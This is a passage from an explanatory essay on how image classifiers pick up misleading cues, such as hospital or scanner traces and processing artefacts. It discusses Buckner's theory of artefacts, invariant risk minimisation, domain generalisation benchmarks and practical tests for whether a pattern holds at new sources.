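These studies are relevant to three separate questions about a pattern: whether it is present at a new hospital, whether it has the same link to the diagnosis there, and whether anyone knows what produces it.

| Pattern | Is the signal present at new hospitals? | Is its link to the diagnosis the same? | Is the cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of left–right marker in COVID-19 X-rays | Not reliably | No | Yes, local practice |
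| Patient's sex as a cue for COVID-19 | Yes | Only if the disease affects the sexes in similar proportions | Partly |
| Tissue pattern that predicts a TP53 mutation | Yes, among TCGA hospitals | Largely | Not from these tests |
| Recorded race in chest X-rays | Yes | It can differ | Partly, including X-ray settings |

A single accuracy figure from a new hospital mixes the first two questions and leaves the third open.

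## Can a pattern be predictive and still mislead?

Philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that the patterns networks respond to in adversarial examples could be processing artefacts, a possibility left out of debates that often treat them as either noise or real patterns in the data. These artefacts are systematic and can be informative, but someone who doesn't know where they come from can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

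Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives a personal example. While living in Germany, Buckner sometimes cycled through a forest where flickering sunlight set off a visual migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura in Germany was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, even though the jagged shape was not a feature of the forest.

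### The Gibbs phenomenon

Another of Buckner's examples comes from mathematics. A Fourier sum approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies. This works well for smooth signals but less well for sudden jumps. Take a square wave that jumps from −1 to +1, stays there for half a cycle and drops back. Its Fourier sum is

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …),

where x is the distance from the jump and a full cycle is 360°. With any finite number of waves, the sum rises above +1 just after the jump and then ripples around the correct value.

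| Number of waves | Distance of the highest peak from the jump | Height of the peak | Overshoot as a share of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18° | 1.182 | 9.12% |
| 25 | 3.6° | 1.179 | 8.96% |
| 125 | 0.72° | 1.179 | 8.95% |

Adding waves moves the overshoot's peak closer to the jump but barely lowers the peak. However many waves the sum includes, the overshoot never falls below about 8.95% of the jump's height. With 125 waves, the peak is a good guide to where the jump is, because it lies within one degree of it, but anyone who reads the signal's value at the peak gets 1.18 instead of 1.

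Doctors meet this problem in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A scanner has time to measure only a limited range of the frequencies that make up an image. According to *Cardiovascular magnetic resonance artefacts*, every unfiltered MRI image therefore contains these ripples at sharp edges, and finer resolution makes them thinner but not weaker. In scans of blood flow in the heart, they often produce a dark rim where bright blood meets darker muscle. Van der Graaf, Bhagirath and colleagues (2014), in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging*, warn that this rim can look like muscle with a poor blood supply. Experienced readers can tell the two apart because the rim usually lasts only a few heartbeats, while a real defect tends to persist.

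A network that used these ripples to find the edge of the heart muscle could do well on new patients if their scanners processed the signal the same way. But if a network were trained to detect poor blood supply, it could mistake them for disease.

### Removing or exploiting an artefact

People who know an artefact's origin can often correct for it or put it to use. In the Doppler effect, a listener hears the pitch of a train's horn drop as the train passes, and might conclude that the horn has changed its note. Suppose the horn sounds at 400 hertz, the train travels at 30 metres per second and sound travels at 340. The listener hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it moves away. Someone who understands the effect can recover the train's speed from these two numbers:

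340 × (439 − 368) / (439 + 368) ≈ 30 metres per second.

Researchers have both reduced the ripples in MRI and made use of them. Sharif, Dharmakumar and colleagues (2013), in *Eliminating dark-rim artifacts in first-pass myocardial perfusion imaging*, made dark rims rarer and smaller by measuring frequencies along lines that radiate from a centre instead of on a rectangular grid. Larriva-Latt, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Fourier Reconstruction using Jump Information with Applications to MRI*, tested several filters, including one that uses the known 9% overshoot to estimate each jump's position and height. Ordinary edge detectors can mistake the ripples for extra jumps. Their method then adds the missing high-frequency waves that such a jump would produce. If the estimates are exact, quadrupling the number of measured waves cuts the typical error to about an eighth, compared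 with a half for an ordinary Fourier sum. They tested the method on artificial signals, not on scans of patients.

Neural networks create artefacts of their own. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explained a checkerboard pattern that appeared in many computer-generated pictures. Image generators often enlarge a small, rough image through an operation called deconvolution, in which each point of the small image adds colour to a square of pixels in the larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start every two pixels, they overlap unevenly. Along a row, pixels alternately receive colour from one square and two. In two dimensions, some pixels receive colour from four squares and others from only one. A network could in theory learn weights that even this out, but in practice networks struggle to.

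The checkerboard pattern appeared even in untrained generators with random weights, so it could not have come from the training pictures. It disappeared when the researchers had the generator resize the image before processing it. Buckner notes that the marks also show that a picture is fake. A developer may therefore want to remove a pattern that an investigator wants to keep, as with other traces that help detect generated images.

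None of this shows that image classifiers rely on processing artefacts to predict labels. Buckner calls it possible, "perhaps even likely", but argues by analogy. Odena and colleagues come closest to a direct link. Attackers compute how much each pixel affects a classifier's output, and this calculation also involves deconvolution, so some pixels can affect the output much more than their neighbours for no good reason. The researchers suggest this might make adversarial perturbations more effective, but did not test it.

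An arbitrary preference for some pixels would also explain only part of the evidence. It could make a network easy to fool, but a new network could not learn to recognise cats from it. An artefact can predict a class only if something in the picture triggers it, as the jump triggers the overshoot. A predictive artefact therefore depends on both the input and the processing, and a change in either can make it fail.

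### Grue emeralds

A pattern can also fit every observation so far and fail on the next one, even when no instrument is at fault. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A grue thing doesn't have to change colour. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

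The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Suppose a thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions, which he called entrenchment. Buckner describes this answer as pessimistic, since the habit might be a historical accident.

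The same problem arises in machine learning. If a held-out test set contained only emeralds examined before t, both rules would get a perfect score. Similarly, the network that sorted stars from moons by their location gave the same answers as sorting by shape would on every image in the original layout.

W. V. Quine replied that people prefer features such as green because natural selection shaped their sense of which things are similar. Ancestors who grouped things in useful ways made better predictions and survived. This would give people some reason to trust that their groupings match natural kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes as groupings that reflect the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. In a passage reproduced in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine adds that science gradually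 replaces this innate sense with standards based on its own theories.

Quine's reply does not fully solve Goodman's puzzle. If t is still in the future, ancestors who grouped things by grue would have made the same successful predictions as those who grouped them by green, so natural selection could not have favoured either group. Buckner leaves open whether Quine's answer works and asks what it implies for patterns that only networks detect. People have no evolved sense that could justify trusting such a pattern. But Quine's view gives no reason to reject it either, because a mature science may use any grouping that leads to successful predictions and theories. Neural networks might therefore give science a different starting point from the one human evolution provided.

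### The case for patterns beyond human perception

Buckner illustrates this with protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its three-dimensional shape. Scientists had long relied on simplified models of the forces involved, but their accuracy seemed to have reached a limit. AlphaFold, a neural network system, beat the best of these models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first international competition. Buckner suggests that it may have succeeded by detecting "interaction fingerprints", which are complex patterns spread along the whole chain. He suggests that these may resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers.

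AlphaFold's success is a fact, but the rest is speculation, and Buckner presents it as such. The study Buckner cites for the fingerprints analysed protein surfaces, so it isn't direct evidence of how AlphaFold predicts folds. A complex, spread-out pattern can also be robust. To show that the fingerprints are non-robust, someone would have to find tiny input changes that reverse the predictions based on them.

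Buckner's other example is stronger. Many animals, and some people, have four types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes instead of the usual three. A bird's plumage may look plain to most people and strikingly patterned to another bird. The extra contrast is a real property of the feathers and may explain why a mating display works, so a pattern can be real even when people cannot see it. Scientists can confirm the contrast by measuring the light that the feathers reflect, but nobody has a similar independent measurement for most of the patterns that image classifiers use.

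Buckner also worries that explanations based on inscrutable features might never give people a sense of understanding. This assumes that people cannot learn to grasp the features, even with special training. But in a study by Delavari and colleagues, training helped ophthalmologists tell patients' sex from retinal photographs.

### Ensembles and containments

A theory of artefacts would need to distinguish different types of non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them in a simple setting, using linear features to separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. For a linear feature f, usefulness under attack has a simple form:

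E[y · f(x)] − ε × (sensitivity of f),

where ε is the largest allowed perturbation and the sensitivity is how far f can move per unit of perturbation. Goh broke the images down into a standard set of basic patterns and plotted the usefulness and robustness of each. The high-frequency patterns were less robust but also less useful, so none of the basic patterns was clearly useful and non-robust. Goh therefore built such features by combining patterns, in two ways.

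An ensemble adds up many weak, fragile features that are nearly independent. The faint checkerboard described earlier is an ensemble of 10,000 pixels, each with a usefulness of only 0.02.

A containment is a feature that combines a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose r always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and an adversary can shift r by at most 0.1. Suppose n is unrelated to the label, with mean 0 and variance 1, and an adversary can shift it by up to 10. Their rescaled sum, f = (r + n)/√2, has a usefulness of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If the adversary can make both shifts at once, this falls to 0.71 − 10.1/√2 ≈ −6.43. By the formal definition, f is useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from r, which is robust.

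The version of the relabelling experiment with fixed targets shows that the experiment found some useful fragile signals and not only containments, which would have made the new networks fail on ordinary photographs. Goh acknowledged this, and Engstrom and colleagues confirmed it in their reply. Ordinary networks may still have some containments. Goh considers finding a short definition of robustness that separates the two types an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that the field needs a more precise definition.

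Buckner thinks science might keep ensembles but should treat containments as unwanted artefacts, because something more reliable, such as r in this example, could always replace them. Buckner's paper describes ensembles as robust, but the ensembles Goh built were non-robust. A deeper difficulty is that Goh's types describe how a feature combines signals, not where those signals come from. The 10,000 weak signals in the checkerboard could come from a fine texture in diseased tissue or from a flaw in a camera's sensor, and the arithmetic would be the same.

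### Buckner's three strategies

Buckner proposes three strategies for deciding which of these features to trust: building a taxonomy, comparing different methods, and judging explanations by several standards.

The taxonomy would first separate features that predict reliably from those that don't, using standard methods such as cross-validation. It would then separate features that people can understand from those they can't, and divide the latter into artefacts and patterns inherent in the data. Researchers would also record which network designs and settings produce each type, as Odena and colleagues did for checkerboard artefacts. Buckner would treat artefacts with more suspicion until someone explains their origin.

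Cross-validation is a weak first test, because a feature that depends on a trace of the data's source will pass if the whole collection shares that trace. Howard and colleagues found a hospital signature in breast cancer slides that would have passed ordinary cross-validation as a reliable predictor of genetic ancestry.

Buckner's division between artefacts and inherent patterns also does not settle whether a pattern will hold up. The ripples in MRI are artefacts, but they mark sharp tissue borders in every patient scanned the same way. Grass does not help a network recognise a cow on a beach, even though the grass behind a cow is a real part of the scene. The trace a scanner leaves in its images is harder to classify, because it is inherent in the files a network receives but is not part of the patient.

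The second strategy, triangulation, comes from sociology, where researchers often have no fully trustworthy method. They ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Buckner suggests training many kinds of network on the same data and treating a feature as less likely to be an artefact if it appears in all of them. But Buckner adds that researchers don't know what to vary if they don't know what causes an artefact.

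Models can agree because of a method they share, as the Gibbs phenomenon shows. When a signal has a sudden jump, Fourier sums with 5, 25 and 125 waves all overshoot it by about 9% of the jump's height. A researcher who compared them might conclude that the overshoot belonged to the signal, but averaging the successive sums, which combines the same waves differently, removes it. Networks that agree with one another may likewise share a bias from their design or have learned the same trace of where the data came from.

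Disagreement between models can also mislead, because a pattern that only some of them detect may still be real. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the useful features behind adversarial examples. Similarly, people with ordinary colour vision might all agree that a bird's plumage was plain, and a single observer with a fourth type of colour cell would be right to disagree.

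Buckner's third strategy is to judge explanations by more than how easily people grasp them. An explanation can also be precise, be factually accurate, fit well with existing theory or hold under many background conditions. An inscrutable feature might do well enough on these measures to make up for being hard to understand. The strategy is sensible for scientists, but it doesn't establish how well a feature does on any of the measures. Researchers want to know whether a pattern still holds at a new hospital or with a new camera, and precision in the old setting cannot make up for failure in the new one.

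The earlier version of Buckner's paper had a different third strategy, based on causal intervention. If a feature is real, changing it should change other things in the world. Medicine that stopped the migraine aura would leave the forest unchanged. If chemists could use an interaction fingerprint to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is not an artefact. Buckner thought this might be too strict as a general requirement, because researchers in some sciences cannot intervene on what they study. It also matters what the researcher changes. An adversarial perturbation shows what the network responds to, but it changes only the picture, not the animal in it.

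### An artefact for one purpose

Buckner concedes that "artefact" is hard to define. If it means a pattern that arises from processing, then whether a pattern is an artefact depends on its origin. But engineers often mean an *unwanted* pattern, and then it depends on what the data is used for. Buckner imagines applying a Fourier sum to a heart's electrical signal, which produces overshoots near sudden changes. Someone measuring the rhythm might welcome the overshoots because they make those changes easier to find, but someone using the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake by treating an overshoot as part of the heart's signal.

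A user's purpose determines which errors matter, but reliability is not a matter of opinion. The overshoot has the same position and height for both users, and each can work out whether it will help. A hospital's signature in an X-ray is misleading evidence of pneumonia but excellent evidence of which hospital took the X-ray. A developer therefore has to ask whether a pattern is reliable for a particular prediction.

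### Can a network's mistake be correct?

In a later paper on bias in comparisons between people and machines, Buckner (2021) argued that the labels networks give adversarial examples may be correct. The papers from 2020 suggest two reasons. First, many adversarial images are artificial, so there may be no fact about what they really show. Second, an image can look like something without looking as if it *is* that thing, just as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Nobody trained image classifiers to make this distinction.

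The first reason applies to nonsense images computed from scratch, but not to a slightly altered photograph of a cat, because the photograph still shows a cat. A network that labels it "dog" may have detected features that usually accompany dogs, but the label is still wrong. Buckner based the second reason on Zhou and Firestone's experiments with human volunteers. Dujmović and colleagues later found weaker agreement between people and networks, which makes that evidence less convincing.

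*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on an internet forum, instead treats adversarial examples as a warning that a network apparently trained to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. This is compatible with Buckner's view that the network has found a predictive pattern. The learned set could match the set of real birds on nearly every ordinary photograph and still differ elsewhere, just as "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald examined before t.

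## How can a pattern be tested before it is trusted?

A developer cannot tell from one source's images, however many there are, whether a pattern is a lasting property of the objects or a trace of the source. In the earlier two-cue example, a visible cue matched the label 85% of the time everywhere, and an invisible cue matched it 95% of the time at source A. The invisible cue might come from the objects and hold everywhere, or it might come from a machine that A happens to use. The images from A would be the same in either case, so no calculation on them can favour one explanation. To tell the two apart, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as a record of which machine took each image, or data from another source.

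### Adding a second source

Suppose the developer also gets images from source C, where the trace matches the label 70% of the time. If the developer mixes equal numbers of images from A and C without recording their source, the trace matches the label in 82.5% of the mixture. The best weight for the trace is then ln(0.825/0.175) = 1.55. This is less than the visible cue's 1.73, so the prediction now follows the visible cue when the two disagree.

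| Training images | Weight of the trace | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at C | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 2.94 | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Half A, half C | 1.55 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Three quarters A, one quarter C | 2.07 | 95% | 70% | 10% |

Mixing the sources helped here partly by luck. With three images from A for every one from C, the trace would still determine the prediction. The same would happen in an equal mixture if the trace matched the label more than 75% of the time at C. If it matched 95% of the time at C, as it does at A, its weight would stay at 2.94 and we would learn nothing from the second source.

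The classifier still uses the trace even with the equal mixture. When both cues agree, its score corresponds to a 96% chance of being right, but at B it is right in only 39% of such cases.

A developer who analyzes each source separately can see that the trace's link to the label differs between A and C, however many images came from each.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical method. It relies on a property of causes. If researchers know all the direct causes of some quantity, the relation between the causes and that quantity should stay the same when other things change, as long as nothing interferes with the quantity itself. The method has three steps:

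- Take every possible set of the measured variables, including the empty set.
- Test whether the quantity's relation to that set is the same in every environment, and discard the set if it is not.
- Report only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets.

One example uses data on gene activity. The activity of one gene varied more in experiments where researchers had disabled other genes than in ordinary conditions, so the empty set of possible causes failed the test. Once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so that gene passed as a possible cause.

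The method names a cue as a cause only if the cue is in every set that passes the test. In the two-cue example, the trace fails the test at A and C, both alone and together with the visible cue. The visible cue passes on its own, but so does the empty set, because the two classes are equally common at both sources. These two sets have no cue in common, so the method would rule out the trace without naming the visible cue as a cause. If the environments are identical, even more sets can pass, and the method avoids a false result by naming no cause.

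Looking for causes by testing every set of variables is hard with photographs. Twenty variables make more than a million sets, and a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that pixels do not cause one another. The causes are things in the world that the camera recorded, and a network would first have to identify them from the pixels.

### Invariant risk minimisation

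Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the variables and test them at the same time. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Write Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. The ideal version of IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

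on the condition that, for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower loss in that environment than w. Low loss makes the features useful, which excludes the empty set, and the condition makes their link to the label the same everywhere.

This is too difficult to solve directly, so in practice they fold w into the representation, multiply the network's output by a number that they fix at 1, and penalise the network if changing that number would help. The practical version minimises

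Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where λ sets how much weight the penalty gets.

In the two-cue example, suppose a classifier uses only the trace, with a weight of 1.55, which is best for the equal mixture. The best weight at A is 2.94, so a larger output would lower the loss there. The best weight at C is 0.85, so a smaller output would lower the loss there. These two slopes of the loss cancel in the mixture, which is why ordinary training stops at 1.55. The IRM penalty squares the slopes before adding them, so they do not cancel. If a classifier uses only the visible cue, with a weight of 1.73, the loss has no slope at either source and the penalty is zero.

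Simpler approaches do not achieve this. A developer could minimise the loss in whichever environment has the highest loss, but Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this amounts to ordinary training with a different mixture of environments. Any mixture of A and C gives the trace a nonzero weight, between 0.85 and 2.94. Another approach trains a network to produce features with the same distribution at every source. But if 34% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 1% at another, a feature that detects pneumonia correctly must have different distributions at the two hospitals. According to *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), such methods often align misleading attributes, such as background or colour, instead of the relevant ones.

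On the coloured digits described earlier, the accuracy of networks trained with IRM fell from 70.8% to 66.9% when the colour link reversed, a far smaller drop than ordinary networks suffered. The best possible score without colour was 75%, because the researchers had made a quarter of the labels disagree with the digits. IRM therefore removed most of the dependence on colour, using only two training environments.

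### How many sources does this take?

Two environments were enough because there was only one misleading cue. With more cues, a network can combine them so that their changes cancel out. Suppose a scanner leaves one trace in an image and file compression leaves another. At one hospital, the scanner trace averages +2 in sick patients and −2 in healthy ones, and the compression trace averages +1 and −1. At a second hospital, the figures are swapped. Each trace varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 1.

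Neither trace has a stable link to the disease, but their sum averages +3 in sick patients and −3 in healthy ones at both hospitals. A classifier using the sum would be right 98.3% of the time at each hospital and would satisfy IRM's condition perfectly. At a third hospital where both links were reversed, it would be right 1.7% of the time.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and others have one that varies with the environment. When everything is linear, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more training environments than independent varying features. With fewer environments, IRM selects a solution that relies on varying features and has a lower training loss than the right classifier. In some cases, a classifier that uses only varying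 features also does better in training than the right one.

Nobody knows how many independent traces a collection of photographs contains, but cameras, lenses, resizing, sharpening and compression each leave several. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect most real problems to have far more varying features than environments.

Their result for non-linear networks is more pessimistic. They construct a classifier that uses only stable features on almost all the training images but uses every feature on images unlike those it trained on. The switch barely affects IRM's penalty, because almost none of the training images trigger it. In an environment where the varying links are reversed, the classifier gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that IRM doesn't exclude such a classifier, but it doesn't show that training would find one, and training evidently didn't find one on the coloured digits.

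### Does it work better than ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) compared IRM and seven other special methods with ordinary training on all sources mixed together. They used seven image collections, each with several sources, and tested every network on a source it had not trained on. They gave each method the same network designs and the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and trained 45,900 networks in all. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point in average accuracy.

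The results also depended on how the researchers chose settings such as IRM's λ. The table shows two ways of choosing them, one using held-out images from the training sources and the other using images from the test source, which a developer would not normally have.

| Training method | Average over seven collections, settings chosen on training sources | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training sources | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test source |
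|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL, which matches feature distributions | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

IRM did much better than ordinary training on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers could look at the test source while choosing IRM's settings. Held-out images from the training sources contain the same misleading colours, so the settings that score best on them let the network use colour, which IRM is meant to prevent.

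Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six collections, a change of source alters the images but probably not the link between image and label. These collections therefore do not really test the situation IRM was designed for. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested that situation by adding artificial misleading correlations to clinical data. The special methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than an ordinary model trained without the added correlation.

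Recent work gives two reasons to be careful with such comparisons. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that ordinary training often wins because many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in misleading correlations. If so, those results don't show that the special methods fail when such changes occur. But *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that recent methods start from networks already trained on huge web collections, so their better scores may come from that earlier training.

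The scores have improved little. In a comparison on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training reached 83.8%, IRM 81.1% and one of the better recent methods 86.4%. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. They found only marginal gains over ordinary training overall, and no method was consistently best. Some gains were larger. In recognising faults in motors, for example, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. But networks trained directly on the target motors' operating conditions scored 99.9%, so most of the gap remained.

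Even unlabelled data from the target source can help a lot. The method in *Distributionally Robust Classification* used a small number of unlabelled target images and improved on ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 6.6% on coloured digits. But the method adapts to a source the developer already knows about. No current training method guarantees that a network will use only patterns that hold at a source nobody has sampled, so developers still have to test the patterns.

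### Leaving out a source

The most direct test is to train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. In the two-cue example, a classifier trained only on A is right on 95% of held-out images from A and 70% of images from C. This 25-point drop reveals the problem even if no one knows what the trace is. Studies of tissue slides have found false patterns by keeping the hospitals used for training and testing separate.

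A drop alone is not enough to determine its cause, because the new source may also have harder cases, blurrier images or a different definition of the disease. If every source shares the trace, there may be no drop.

A good average can also hide a failure. Suppose one portable machine took a tenth of a new hospital's images, and a network is right on only 20% of those but 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 83%, which looks like a modest decline. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found coherent groups of images within widely used benchmarks where the usual link between accuracy before and after a shift did not hold. Developers should therefore report results by machine, department and type of patient, as well as for the whole source.

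The left-out source also can't be used to choose between networks. If a team tries 50 networks and keeps the one that does best at the new hospital, it needs another hospital for the test.

### Predicting the source

A developer can also test whether a network's features reveal where an image came from by freezing the network and training a simple classifier to predict the source from those features. The classifier often succeeds. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues, who identified which collection a brain scan came from with 71.5% accuracy. The medical centre was also easy to predict from the features of pathology models.

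A positive result shows that the features differ between sources, but the reason may be harmless, such as one hospital treating older patients. Comparing only images with the same label and from similar patients helps rule out such reasons. The test also cannot show whether the network uses the information in its answers, since networks often represent information that hardly affects their output.

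Failure to predict the source doesn't guarantee that a pattern will hold up either, as the two-cue example shows. The trace has the value +1 in half the images at A and half the images at C, so the source can't be predicted from the trace alone. Only its agreement with the visible cue differs, from 81.5% at A to 64% at C. The best possible classifier using this difference would name the right source 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Yet a network trained at A follows that trace and is wrong 90% of the time at B. The test detects traces that are more common at one source than another, but it can miss a trace that is equally common everywhere if its link to the label varies between sources.

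### Balancing the labels

A network may use the source of the data as a clue to the label. A developer can remove that clue by making each label equally common at every source, so that knowing the hospital, for example, gives no information about the disease. If performance on mixed held-out data falls after balancing, some of the earlier performance came from recognising the source. The pneumonia networks' performance fell in this way when researchers made the disease equally common at two hospitals.

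Balancing the classes across sources does not remove shortcuts within a source. In the two-cue example, both classes are already equally common at A and C, and the trace is still misleading. The developer would have to balance the trace within each class, which requires knowing what the trace is and can mean discarding most of the data. Of 1,000 images from A, the trace matches the label in 950 and contradicts it in 50. To balance them, the developer would keep all 50 contradicting images and only 50 of the 950 matching ones.

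Developers can instead keep every image and give the rare ones more weight, but then 50 images have as much influence as the other 950, so chance features of those 50 matter more. Balancing one trace also does not correct for others that nobody has recorded.

### Classifying the background

A developer who doesn't know what a trace looks like can still check whether parts of an image that should be useless predict the label. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which Dhar and Shamir did this. They cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch of apparently blank background from a corner of each image and trained new networks on the patches alone.

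| Collection | Accuracy from blank patches | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Faces B, portraits | 87.8% | 3.57% |
| Kvasir, images from inside the digestive tract | 30.75% | 12.5% |

A patch of a portrait with no face in it should not identify the person. It could if, for example, each person sat for all their portraits in one session, and the lights and camera were set slightly differently for each session. Earlier work by Model and Shamir found the same effect in every collection of single-object pictures they tested. The effect was strongest where one team had taken all the pictures under controlled conditions, which researchers often use to avoid irrelevant differences.

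The test shows that the background contains enough information for a shortcut, but not that a network trained on whole portraits uses it, since the face may be an easier clue. The developer can check this by swapping the backgrounds of portraits and giving them to the trained network. A blank patch can also carry information about the subject rather than the image's source. For example, a camera with automatic exposure will make the same grey wall look darker behind a white cup than behind a black one, so the wall's brightness carries information about the cup. This will hold wherever people use that camera in the same way.

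For images with no blank area, a common alternative is a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Majeed and colleagues made heat maps for 12 network designs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to Erukude and colleagues, the maps highlighted the lungs in only a few cases and often highlighted printed text or areas outside the body. But a heat map shows only which areas affected the answer, not what in those areas affected it. If a scanner leaves faint noise across the whole X-ray, a network that relies on the noise over the lungs will produce a reassuring map, with the lungs highlighted.

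Erukude and colleagues propose transforming whole images instead. One method is the wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine variation while preserving information about where each occurs. Another is the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median value in its neighbourhood. They retrained networks on transformed images from six collections, and suggest that a developer should be suspicious if accuracy does not fall.

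| Collection | Original images | Wavelet transform | Median filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, varied web photographs | 59% | 50% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Natural Images, varied photographs | 85% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CT scans of lungs | 70% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
| COIL-20, objects on a turntable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yale Faces | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Caltech 20, mixed sources | 36.6% | 35% | 39% | 36% |

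Accuracy fell for the two collections of varied photographs and stayed level or rose for most of the others, which fits the proposal. But the evidence is thin. Yale Faces has 165 images, and only 15% were used for testing, so the rise from 70% to 80% is a difference of two or three pictures. COIL-20 may have stayed at 100% because its objects are easy to recognise in any form. Erukude and colleagues also warn that a collection that passes may still have other kinds of bias. Blank patches give a much clearer answer where they are available.

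### Recording the same object again

All the tests so far compare different objects, so a developer can always mistake a difference in the objects for a difference in the recording. Changing the recording while keeping the same object avoids this problem. The developer can process an existing file in several ways, such as by saving it at different JPEG settings, and check whether the network's answer changes. It takes more work to photograph or scan the object again on another machine, as researchers did with breast cancer slides.

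Suppose the trace at A came from two machines, one used mostly for class +1 and the other mostly for class −1. If the developer records every object on both machines, a network trained at A will label each recording by the machine that made it, so most objects will get two different labels. If the developer records every object only on the first machine, the network will put them all in class +1 and be right half the time. The objects have not changed in either case, so the machine must be responsible for the labels.

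Reprocessing an existing file tests less than making a new recording, because the file already contains traces of how it was made. For example, saving a compressed image at higher quality does not undo the first compression. Scanning the slide again avoids this problem, but the slide still has the same stain from the same laboratory, so a new scan cannot show whether the pattern depends on the stain.

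If the answer changes on the second machine, the network may have relied on a trace of the first machine, or the second machine may have missed a fine detail that belongs to the tissue. To tell these apart, a developer can train a new network on recordings from the second machine. If the new network recovers the lost accuracy on new patients, the second machine captured useful information that the first network had not learned to use in that form. If no network can recover the accuracy, the detail may be missing from the new recordings, or it may never have belonged to the tissue.

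### Training without the suspected cue

A developer who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue should remove it from both the training and test images, then retrain and test the network. Removing the cue only from the test images is misleading, since a network can fail on filtered images merely because it has never seen any.

A loss of accuracy on held-out images is easy to misread unless the cue's removal is also tested at another source. Removing the trace would lower a network's accuracy at A from 95% to 85%, making the trace look like a valuable feature, but would raise its accuracy at B from 10% to 85%. A cue was probably a trace if removing it lowers accuracy at the original source but not elsewhere. If accuracy falls at every source tested, the cue was useful at all of them.

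A network retrained without the cue may lose no accuracy even if the original network used it, because the retrained one may have switched to another trace. If a filter removes fine tissue texture along with scanner noise, a drop in accuracy at every source could come from losing the texture.

Randomly changing the training images works in a similar way, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a form of feature removal. It helps with images from a new source if the developer happens to pick changes that cancel the misleading correlation. For example, Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring alone made a network much less sensitive to how files had been processed but had little effect on its sensitivity to the camera used.

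### What each origin would look like

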